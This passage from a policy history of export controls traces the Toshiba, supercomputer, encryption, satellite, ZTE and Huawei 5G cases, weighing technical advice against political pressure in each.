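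The import ban shrank because of its cost to American companies. Many of them bought Toshiba's components or sold its machines, and their lobbying made Congress reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). Toshiba also hired lobbyists. The administration argued that Japan and Norway had already tightened their laws and that the problem went well beyond two companies.

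The trade act of August 1988 banned imports from only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, so Toshiba could still sell televisions in the United States. Congress also barred federal agencies from buying from the two parent companies for three years, with exceptions. These penalties were heavier than those in Japan, where a court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines, and gave two executives suspended sentences.

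### The price of control

Months before the scandal broke, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had argued for narrower controls. In *Balancing the National Interest*, published in January 1987, the panel supported cooperation with allies to keep military technology from the Soviet Union but also wanted policy to protect Western economies. It estimated that the controls cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and about $9 billion a year, and it wanted the government to drop controls on goods the Soviets could get elsewhere. A consultant to the panel complained that the Defense Department "has really sat on that process", according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*.

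The Defense Department had its own estimate, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. It estimated that the restricted technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. At both ends of the range, the department assumed that the United States must spend $14.60 to offset each dollar the Soviets saved. If the true ratio were 5 to 1, the U.S. spending avoided by the controls would fall to between $2.5 billion and $5 billion.

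The $9 billion estimate was shaky too. The panel itself pointed out that the control list's categories did not match those in the government's trade statistics, so nobody could properly measure how controls affected exports. Neither figure settled the question, and the Toshiba case soon drew attention away from the panel's argument. The panel still got some of what it wanted. The 1988 trade act that punished Toshiba also led the Commerce Department to loosen controls on smaller computers and required it to publish a definition of a supercomputer.

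### Supercomputers and the moving threshold

Officials treated supercomputers as dangerous because they could be used to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only important producers, agreed to control exports of about ten named machines. The controls were easy to enforce while the machines were huge, rare and hard to run without the manufacturer's help. But the two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that decisions seemed arbitrary.

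After the 1988 act, the Commerce Department proposed a public threshold of 160 million calculations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. It later adopted a broader measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which gives the maximum speed of a machine's hardware. Real programs usually run slower. The AI chip thresholds that BIS has used since 2022 are also based on theoretical speed.

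The United States and Japan set the supercomputer threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1991. By 1993, companies making desktop workstations for engineers found that their products counted as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics that year, an employee asked him to raise the limit. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan agreed only to 1,500, which took effect in early 1994.

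In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from Stanford to put the next change on a firmer footing. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls on computers make sense only if three things are true:

- Some important military tasks need very fast computers.
- A hostile country has the skill to carry out those tasks.
- Governments can actually keep the computers from that country.

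To find a sensible threshold for supercomputer export controls, researchers looked for the fastest computer that governments could no longer control. They considered how small it was, how many units the maker sold, whether dealers resold it and whether a buyer could speed it up by adding processors. They put this lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in mid-1995. Then they asked military and government engineers for the slowest machine on which each task was still practical, and found one cluster of tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. A threshold below the lower limit would burden exporters without stopping anyone, while one above the start of a cluster would allow exports of computers that could do tasks in it. The sensible range in 1995 was therefore between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS.

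Goodman and colleagues expected that range to close soon. They projected that the limit of what governments could control would reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, passing the first cluster, and exceed 16,000 before 2000, passing the second. They recommended a review at least once a year and warned that the policy might stop making sense altogether.

The administration's new rules of January 1996 followed the study in part. American exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use in China, Russia and other countries of concern without a licence, but they needed one to sell computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more to military and weapons organisations there. The exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they were dealing with. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

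Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The team also had not assessed what hostile countries could do with them, although the departments had asked it to. Its lead author said the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, less than half the speed the Stanford team thought controllable. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how such computers could help countries design nuclear weapons, but according to Commerce, nobody used it in the decision.

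GAO also found that countries of concern could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. This doesn't quite answer the Stanford argument, which was mainly about American machines leaking through dealers and resale. The two sides exchanged replies in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing but didn't settle the disagreement. GAO did show convincingly that the administration relaxed the rules without finding out what the military risk was.

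In 1997 news broke that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes how the news gave the initiative to members of Congress who worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, after years in which industry lobbyists had won nearly every dispute.

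In the defence bill for fiscal 1998, Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. Officials had 10 days to object, and Commerce had to check every machine after delivery. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and China did not always let them in. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days.

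The waiting period was long for an industry that brought out faster chips every few months. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement showing tanks around its new Power Mac G4, joking that the government classed the computer as a weapon. Clinton had already announced a higher limit that summer, but the waiting period had not ended. Congress later cut it to 60 days.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What caught up with it |
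|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Engineers' workstations, by 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Machines of 4,000 to 5,000, beyond control by mid-1995 according to Goodman and colleagues |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries of concern, 2,000 for military ones | New desktops of 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |
| 2002 | 190,000 for countries of concern | Clusters of ordinary computers |

The desktop figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 2004, a typical office computer was three to six times as fast as the machines that Congress had wanted officials to inspect one by one in 1998. Successive presidents kept the controls workable by raising the limit, to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. Yet the 1998 requirements persisted, as a theory of blame avoidance predicts. An attempt in the House to repeal them failed by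 207 votes to 217 in May 2003.

The technical advice held up better than the rules or the criticism of that advice. Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, repeated their test in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* in 1998. They concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker, because they found few tasks that were vital, within a hostile country's abilities and impossible on computers it could already get.

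### Encryption

Congress and the press mostly pushed for tighter controls in the machine-tool and computer cases. On encryption, they mostly pushed for looser controls, against officials who worked in secret.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

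Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption as a munition and relied on the National Security Agency (NSA) for technical judgement. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so every strong product sold abroad could make its work harder. It had no reason to tell a software company which product would cause it trouble, since that would show foreign governments what it could read. Under a 1992 understanding with the software industry, companies got quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore sold a 128-bit version in the United States and offered a 40-bit version to foreigners.

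The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, repeatedly told Congress that criminals and terrorists would use unbreakable encryption to defeat court-ordered wiretaps. The law did not restrict encryption inside the United States, but export controls still helped the FBI because a company that wanted to sell one product worldwide had to weaken it for everyone. In 1993 the government offered a compromise, the NSA-designed Clipper chip, which had strong encryption but required two federal agencies to hold copies of the keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a device that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the official access and keep the encryption, and the *New York Times* put his discovery on its front page.

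Congress had meanwhile used the 1994 defence bill to ask for outside advice. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, appointed 16 people under Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state. They included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Thirteen of them accepted security clearances and heard the agencies' secret evidence, which let them test the argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) unanimously concluded that the country could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, and that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

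The committee accepted that the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption and that this helped intelligence agencies. Instead of abolishing them, it proposed relaxing them in steps, starting by making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. It also advised the government not to push the public into systems that gave officials a copy of the key. Other specialists thought 56 bits was already too weak. In January 1996 seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, had recommended at least 75 bits for commercial use.

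The administration accepted the committee's 56-bit figure but attached the condition the committee had warned against. From January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys. Clinton also moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce, which looked like a victory for industry but gave the Justice Department a say in licensing.

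Companies, civil liberties groups and newspapers kept up the pressure, and Congress split. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Republican, sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee, whose members had heard the agencies' case in private, rewrote it so that encryption sold inside the United States would have to give the police access. The Commerce Committee rejected a similar plan, and the House never voted on any version. Members who worked closely with the agencies tended to support them, while those who heard more from companies and voters tended not to, but that alone doesn't show which group had the better evidence.

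In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, publicly undermined the case for the 56-bit limit by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a custom-built machine costing under $250,000. The machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Two months later the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a new version of Goodlatte's bill, and a federal appeals court had ruled that the controls on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 Commerce let companies sell retail encryption of any strength, after a single technical review, to almost any buyer outside countries the United States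 listed as sponsors of terrorism.

The final encryption export rule was looser than the National Research Council had advised in 1996. Contrary to the usual theory, public attention had not pushed officials towards restriction, because voters saw themselves as users of encryption and feared being spied on. The companies wanted the same outcome as their customers, so publicity strengthened their position. The NSA had no equivalent of the smashed Toshiba stereo to show the public what it stood to lose, and describing the loss would have made it worse.

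The FBI's fears did not come true quickly. American courts reported that investigators encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps in 2000 and could still read the messages in all of them. The problem grew later, when phone makers and messaging services began to encrypt by default, and export controls on American products could have done little about foreign and free software. In 2015 researchers found that the old limits had left a weakness, because many websites still accepted the short keys designed for export in the 1990s and an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

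## 1998 to 2014: satellites after the Cox report

While the Clinton administration was making concessions on encryption, a scandal over satellites pushed Congress towards tighter controls. Since 1988, American companies had been able to launch their satellites on China's cheap Long March rockets. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress required the president to sign a waiver for these exports. The launches carried a risk because China built some Long March rockets from the same boosters as its long-range nuclear missiles, so advice that made the rockets more reliable might also make the missiles more reliable.

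### Two failure reviews

In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Apstar-2, a satellite built by the American company Hughes. Hughes engineers spent months investigating the failure with Chinese colleagues. The Pentagon later concluded that the engineers had shown China serious flaws in its models of the forces on the fairing, the nose cone that covers the satellite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair up to 2003, the Commerce Department had licensed the satellite. One Commerce licensing officer cleared Hughes's report for release to China without asking State or Defense.

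In February 1996 another Long March rocket tipped over at lift-off and hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral. China reported six deaths, but other estimates were as high as 100. Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the guidance unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover more launches, so China's launch company asked a Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, to chair one.

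Lim's group included engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies, and met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing. Its report, about 200 pages long, suggested two other possible locations for the fault and recommended tests. The Chinese engineers ran the tests, dropped their original explanation and found the fault in one of those locations. Loral later said that the group had merely agreed with China's own finding, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese engineers' change of explanation.

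Loral had faxed the report to China in May 1996 without a licence. A Pentagon analyst learned of it from a trade newspaper, and the State Department told both companies to stop.

The Pentagon's technology security office concluded in 1997 that the two companies had harmed national security, and Air Force intelligence had raised similar concerns. The CIA disagreed, according to the Associated Press' *Cos. Helped CIA Gather China Data* (1998). A joint team from several agencies then took a middle position. It thought the review might have helped China find the fault sooner, but it worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, which could help them improve all their rockets and missiles. In 1976, Bucy's task force had wanted to guard this kind of know-how above finished products.

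There was also disagreement about how much the lessons from satellite rockets apply to missiles. The CIA compared the two in 11 categories of technology and judged six the same, four similar, and only the warhead unique to missiles. It put guidance, the subject of Loral's review, in the "similar" group, which officials have to assess case by case. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Long March rockets were longer than the missiles, flexed more in flight and had bigger nose cones, or fairings. His objection is stronger against the Hughes findings about fairings than against the general lessons about finding faults. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* argued that the fairing lessons would still help China launch military satellites.

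### Six months from story to statute

Officials had known about Loral's report for nearly two years when the *New York Times* revealed on 4 April 1998 that a grand jury was investigating both companies. That February, President Clinton had approved the export of another Loral satellite to China, although the Justice Department had warned that doing so could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Among the stories that followed, *Satellite Maker Gave Report to China Before Telling U.S.* (Gerth 1998) reported in May that Loral had admitted sending the report without first consulting federal officials.

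On 18 June the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate. Members entered seven of Gerth's articles into the Congressional Record that day, according to its index (1998). The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured the newspaper's series for prompting investigations and "significant changes in policy". But the head of the Justice Department's campaign finance task force wrote that summer that the allegation that Schwartz had bought the approval probably did not merit investigation. He still wanted an independent prosecutor to dispose of it because it involved the president.

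In October 1998, before the Cox committee had finished its report, Congress used the defence bill for fiscal 1999 to move all commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list, which covers goods that the United States controls as arms. The committee approved its classified report on 30 December, and a public version came out only on 25 May 1999, ten weeks after the transfer had taken effect. Members had voted based on news stories, hearings and partial accounts of classified studies, though later official accounts often describe the transfer as a result of the Cox report.

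In 1998 Congress reversed Clinton's 1996 decision to move communications satellites from State to Commerce. The move to Commerce could not have caused Loral's violation, because Intelsat 708 had State Department licences and Lim's group did its work months before the move took effect. The Hughes case gave Congress a better argument, because Commerce had cleared the report on its own. The Defense Department had also failed to monitor three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996, because it monitored only satellites that State had licensed.

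By April 1998, though, the administration had closed both gaps on paper. It had made State responsible for licensing any help with failed launches and had required Pentagon monitors for satellites that Commerce licensed. It was unclear how well the monitoring worked. Al Coates, an Air Force officer who had monitored launches in China, said that Hughes employees were often careless in conversation and that his superiors did not respond when he reported problems. Congress could have written stronger monitoring into law and left ordinary satellites with Commerce. Instead, it required monitoring and also moved satellite licensing to State.

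### What changed for an exporter

Satellite makers now needed export licences under the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The law also took away the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list, although the president could ease controls on any other dual-use product once foreign companies sold the same thing. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) noted that Congress had treated no other dual-use goods this way.

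A company had to obtain a technical assistance agreement from State before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and so before it could bid properly. Companies reported that the average wait for an agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The 2006 average was longer than Commerce's 90-day limit for disputed applications. One large manufacturer said that notifying Congress of a major sale added at least two more months.

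For most launches outside allied countries, the company also had to pay for Pentagon monitors. Because this requirement depended on where the launch took place, it had odd results. Monitors had to be in Russia to watch over a table for holding a satellite, even after the satellite was gone, but no law required them to attend talks about modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket. The Defense Department could choose to monitor such talks at its own expense.

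Makers of small parts had the same problem as satellite makers, because the munitions list covered any component modified for a satellite, and the part stayed under American control abroad. Suppose a French company puts $1 million of American parts into a $100 million satellite and wants to sell it to Brazil. Under ITAR it needs the US government's permission, however small the American share. Under Commerce's usual rule it needs none, because controlled American parts make up less than 25 per cent of the satellite's value. The company therefore has a good reason to buy a Swiss or German part if it can find one, even if the American part is better.

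Allied customers got little relief because Congress had classified exports by type rather than destination. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and another 4 per cent with conditions, and rejected or returned about six licences.

### Measuring the damage

The main study of the costs is the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). For the study, BIS sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units and received 202 usable replies. The study also compares the American share of the satellite market before and after the transfer.

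| American share of | Before | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The size of the fall in American companies' share depends on which satellites are counted. In the late 1990s these companies built large fleets of low-orbit satellites, such as those of the telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar, and the end of that work would have cut their share under any export law. The drop is 19 points with those fleets included and 10 points for geostationary satellites alone.

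The "before" period is also an imperfect baseline, because the State Department still controlled most commercial communications satellites in 1994 and 1995, the first two years of that period. Satellites take years to build, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered before the law changed, yet the American share was already falling.

The collapse in telecoms investment after 2000 might also explain the smaller American share. World revenue from making satellites averaged about $10 billion a year both before and after the change, so a smaller market cannot by itself explain a smaller share. But that total includes government satellites, and it could hide a slump in the commercial orders that American companies depended on.

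European competition is harder to dismiss. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, which introduced three new basic models between 2002 and 2006, while American makers had introduced none since 1999. The American share of the commercial launch market also halved, from 40 to 20 per cent, and the Air Force team attributed the fall mainly to price and the end of the low-orbit fleets.

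The companies blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue. They had an interest in a high figure because they wanted looser rules, and BIS stood to regain its authority if the rules were loosened. State had denied about 1 per cent of their applications, so the lost sales were mostly to customers who had gone elsewhere because of delay. No outsider could check how many of those customers would otherwise have bought from American companies.

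Other findings from the survey did not help the industry's case. Total sales rose 44 per cent between 2003 and 2006, and the workforce grew by 22 per cent. Exports never exceeded 10.5 per cent of revenue.

The behaviour of buyers is more persuasive evidence than the market shares. European companies advertised products as "ITAR-free". The European Space Agency studied the effect of the American rules, and a European maker redesigned a star tracker, an instrument that steers a satellite by the stars, to replace its American components with French ones. Over a third of the surveyed companies said that ITAR-free products had affected them. Complying with export rules cost small suppliers the equivalent of nearly 8 per cent of their foreign sales, against about 1 per cent for the largest companies. The law probably caused part of the lost market share, but the data can't show how much.

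### China's rockets

The law ended much of China's commercial launch business. China launched four American satellites in December 1998 and June 1999 under earlier approvals, but no president signed a waiver for another under the new rules. American export controls also covered satellite parts, so European satellites that contained them could not fly on a Long March either. China had no commercial launches between 2000 and late 2003. European companies later built some satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them from 2005.

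China's rockets had meanwhile become reliable. By October 2003 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row since the failures. Help from American engineers could explain this, but so could ordinary improvement by engineers who had just lost three foreign satellites. When Cox's report came out, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* that nobody knew how China had used the advice. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had judged in 1998 that any transfers improved China's missiles "only incrementally".

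China's own programme continued after it lost foreign customers. In 2010 it launched 15 rockets, all for domestic purposes, one more than the United States launched.

### Why it took fourteen years

Congress had taken the decision away from the president, so only Congress could return it. Bills to move communications satellites back to Commerce failed in 2000 and 2001, as did a narrower proposal to let companies send marketing information to close allies without a licence. Settlements prolonged the scandal. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

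Political incentives help explain why the restriction stayed in place after the alarm faded, as the theory of blame avoidance predicts. Its cost fell hardest on small companies that few voters had heard of, while a member of Congress who voted to loosen it could expect an opponent's advertisements to mention China. Large manufacturers had less reason to fight it because they did most of their business at home, where sales were growing.

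In October 2009 Congress gave Defense and State 180 days to assess the risk of taking satellites off the munitions list, but the departments took two and a half years. SpaceDaily's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011) reported that their interim report found the risk of moving communications satellites off the list manageable. Gregory Schulte, a Pentagon official, said the final review had gone through the list "item by item, technology by technology", according to *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls*.

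The final report of April 2012 recommended moving control of communications satellites without classified components, less capable imaging satellites and most of their parts from State to Commerce. The Obama administration was already loosening controls on other goods, so its departments were hardly neutral. But they still wanted State to keep control of military satellites, the sharpest imaging satellites and any help with foreign launches.

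Much of the report supports defenders of the 1998 law. The departments called failure reviews the greatest risk, and said they knew of no unauthorised transfer in more than 100 launches the Pentagon had monitored. They counted at least 26 major cases since 2006 that linked China to the acquisition of controlled American technology. They also disclosed that the rule on American parts had stopped China from buying a working fleet of European imaging satellites.

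They therefore proposed to keep refusing licences for China, even for a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector. This probably made reform easier to vote for, because members could help companies that export to Europe and Japan without loosening controls on China. The House included a reform provision in its defence bill in May 2012, though The Space Review reported that sceptics doubted it would become law that year.

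The defence bill that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013 restored the president's power to decide which export control list satellites belonged on, but barred their export to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. State and Commerce published the new rules in May 2014. Control of most satellites and parts moved to Commerce that November, 16 years after Congress had voted to take it away from the department. Engineers still need the State Department's permission to help a foreign company find out why its rocket failed.

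## 2018 to 2022: ZTE, Huawei and Britain's 5G networks

In the satellite case, Congress took a decision away from the president for 14 years. In 2018 the Senate tried something similar over ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, but the attempt failed within five weeks.

### A penalty reversed

ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. BIS also held a seven-year denial order in reserve in case the company broke the agreement. A denial order bars anyone from supplying a company with goods covered by US export rules. It is harsher than a place on the Entity List, where suppliers can apply for a licence.

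In April 2018 BIS imposed the order after finding that ZTE had lied about punishing 35 employees involved in the Iran sales. ZTE had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. Officials needed no technical advice, since the question was whether ZTE had done what it said. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

On 13 May 2018 President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and that he had told Commerce to get it done. The next day he linked the case to his trade talks with China and pointed out that ZTE bought many parts from American companies. Commerce announced terms in June: a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held as security, new directors and managers, and ten years of oversight by monitors whom BIS would choose. The president had announced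 the outcome before officials settled the terms, though a defender of the deal could argue that having monitors inside ZTE was better than bankrupting it.

Senators of both parties objected, and a group led by Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, added an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have restored the denial order until the president certified that ZTE had obeyed American law for a year and was cooperating with investigators. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. The House's version did not include the amendment, and Trump lobbied Republicans against it. Commerce lifted the order on 13 July, and a week later negotiators from the two chambers dropped the amendment. Negotiators on a later defence bill also dropped the GAIN AI Act, a measure on chip exports.

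The negotiators kept a ban on federal agencies buying Huawei or ZTE equipment, or contracting with companies that used it. The White House could accept this much more easily because it did not reduce American chipmakers' sales or affect the president's deal with Xi. The same bill contained ECRA, so Congress gave the president broad new powers over exports after removing a provision that would have limited his use of existing ones.

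BIS published its finding against ZTE, so anyone can check why it imposed the order. No advice to the president on lifting the order is public, so it is unknown whether he overrode his advisers or never asked them. Intelligence chiefs told senators in February 2018 that they would not recommend ZTE or Huawei phones to Americans, but that advice was about buying from ZTE, while the president was deciding whether to let American companies sell to it.

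### Britain's bargain with Huawei

On the day Commerce announced the denial order, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned telecoms operators against using ZTE equipment. The NCSC is the public-facing part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The NCSC said British networks already contained a lot of Huawei equipment, and that adding a second Chinese supplier would defeat the precautions it had taken with Huawei.

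Those precautions were unusual. Huawei had supplied British networks since 2003. Since 2010 it had paid for an evaluation centre in Banbury, where security-cleared British staff examined its products, including the source code, under the NCSC's direction. The NCSC assumed from the start that the Chinese state might one day order Huawei to turn its equipment against Britain, and tried to ensure that the networks could survive this. Inspectors found poor engineering, and in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that Huawei had made "no material progress" on faults identified the year before. Ciaran Martin, who ran the NCSC and chaired that board, said that bad engineering was not direct evidence of deliberate back doors, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020).

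Ministers had to decide how much Huawei equipment to allow in Britain's 5G, or fifth-generation, mobile networks. Although Britain was buying equipment rather than exporting it, the decision raised the same conflict between security and commerce. The government began a review of telecoms suppliers in October 2018. In April 2019 a newspaper reported that the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that takes such decisions, had agreed to allow Huawei a limited role. Theresa May, then prime minister, sacked her defence secretary over the leak, though he denied responsibility, and left the final decision to her successor, Boris Johnson.

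On 28 January 2020 ministers announced limits on "high-risk vendors" in telecoms networks, and the NCSC (2020) published the advice behind them the same day. Operators were to keep these vendors out of the core of their networks, the part that identifies users, directs traffic and holds sensitive data. They could still buy the vendors' equipment for the access network, the masts and antennas that connect phones to the core, up to a cap of 35 per cent of an operator's 5G base stations and 35 per cent of the traffic passing through them. They had three years to meet the cap. They were also to keep the equipment away from sites important to national security, and never to use two high-risk vendors in one network.

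The NCSC preferred a cap to a ban because banning Huawei would make a hostile act by China harder but a nationwide equipment failure worse. Britain had only three suppliers of radio equipment: Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson. If suppliers share a country's masts equally, a fault that disables everything one of them made stops a third of the masts when there are three suppliers and half when there are two. The NCSC admitted that it had set the cap at 35 per cent by judgement rather than calculation. Emily Taylor, who runs the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, told the Defence Committee that the figure was close to Huawei's existing market share. The cap cost Vodafone little, since Huawei made about a third of its radio equipment, but BT used Huawei for two-thirds of its 4G base stations and expected to pay £500 million.

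Critics argued that keeping Huawei out of the core would protect less and less, because fast 5G services need computing close to the user and sensitive functions would therefore move out towards the masts. The NCSC replied that engineers could still group these functions and isolate them wherever they were located. Robert Strayer, the State Department's senior cybersecurity official, rejected the distinction between core and access altogether, and Cotton told the British committee that American, Australian and Japanese experts disagreed with the NCSC. The NCSC pointed out that the few governments with complete bans had published no technical detail to support them. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell who was right, though the NCSC had given its critics an argument to examine.

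On paper, ministers followed the advice almost exactly. According to the advice, the government had also asked the NCSC to consider publishing it, and the telecoms ministry supported it. Ministers had a motive for wanting a cap rather than a ban, since they estimated that even the January restrictions would cost about £1.5 billion and delay 5G by a year. But the NCSC said it had long given operators similar advice in private, and ministers followed the published advice against the wishes of Washington and many of their own MPs.

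### The March rebellion

The rebels tried to amend a minor bill meant to help tenants in blocks of flats get broadband. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, proposed an amendment to stop operators using high-risk vendors after 31 December 2022 (Hansard, *Telecommunications Infrastructure (Leasehold Property) Bill*, 2020). The government defeated it by 306 votes to 282 on 10 March 2020 (ITV News, *PM survives Tory rebellion over Huawei*, 2020). Johnson had won an 80-seat majority three months earlier, but he would have lost this vote if 13 more MPs had changed sides.

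The Irish Times' *Boris Johnson survives backbench rebellion on Huawei's 5G role* reported 38 Conservative rebels. *UK government keeps Huawei rebels at bay, for now* (2020), in the trade publication Telecoms.com, reported 36 rebels and 22 abstentions. The government would have to return to Parliament because the NCSC's advice had no legal force, and by either tally it could not count on winning again.

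Ministers had already begun to make concessions. On 4 March a junior minister, Matt Warman, had promised to "work to move towards no involvement of high-risk vendors", which Duncan Smith quoted in the debate. In a letter to MPs posted on Nus Ghani's website, the government said the flats bill was the wrong place for the argument and promised a telecoms security bill by the summer, on which the NCSC would, exceptionally, give evidence. In January ministers had promised to review the cap and work with allies to develop other suppliers, so that Britain could in time reduce its need for high-risk equipment. Warman's promise went a little further, but neither included a date. The NCSC still held to the 35 per cent cap, which it restated at the end of March, and it told the Defence Committee that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

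### The American rule of May 2020

The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, with limited effect. Many foreign-made components contained too little American technology to fall under the controls, and Huawei had stockpiled others or replaced them with chips of its own design. The NCSC looked at the redesigned products in late 2019 and thought it could cope with them.

On 15 May 2020 Commerce ended this workaround. Its new rule required a foreign factory to get an American licence to make a Huawei-designed chip if it used American tools or software, however small the American share. Nearly every advanced chip factory used such tools, and the three leading makers of chip-design software all had ties to the United States. As a result, Huawei could no longer find anyone to make the chips it designed.

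Nine days later the British government announced a new review. In its published summary, the NCSC described four possible outcomes. Huawei could break American law, which it had ruled out, or Washington could relent, which looked unlikely. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' standard chips, which was risky for a company whose software engineering had already worried inspectors. Or Huawei and its partners could build chips with new tools free of American technology, which would normally take decades. British inspectors would then have to vouch for equipment made in a hurry with tools they had never seen. The rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending its designs to the evaluation centre in Banbury, because the centre belonged to a listed company.

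The NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei's future 5G equipment. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, told the Commons that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. He expected these orders and the January restrictions together to delay 5G by two to three years and to cost up to £2 billion. Parts of the ban followed the NCSC's advice, but ministers went further in others.

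| Huawei equipment | NCSC's advice, July 2020 | Ministers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5G, redesigned because of the American rule | Do not use | No purchases after 2020 |
| 5G, unaffected by the rule | Use under supervision | No purchases after 2020, removal by the end of 2027 |
| 5G, already installed | Keep under supervision | Removal by the end of 2027 |
| Fibre broadband | Allow for a short transition | Consult operators on a short transition |
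| 2G, 3G and 4G, already installed | Keep under supervision | No removal order |

### New facts or political cover?

The simplest reading is that the NCSC changed its advice because the facts changed. It held to the cap through months of American lobbying and a near-defeat in the Commons, and altered it only after the rule that disrupted Huawei's supply of chips. Its advice on fibre broadband also suited nobody politically. Nokia was the only other established supplier, and the NCSC judged that excluding Huawei was probably riskier than keeping it for a while. An agency looking for an excuse to expel a Chinese company would be unlikely to give that advice.

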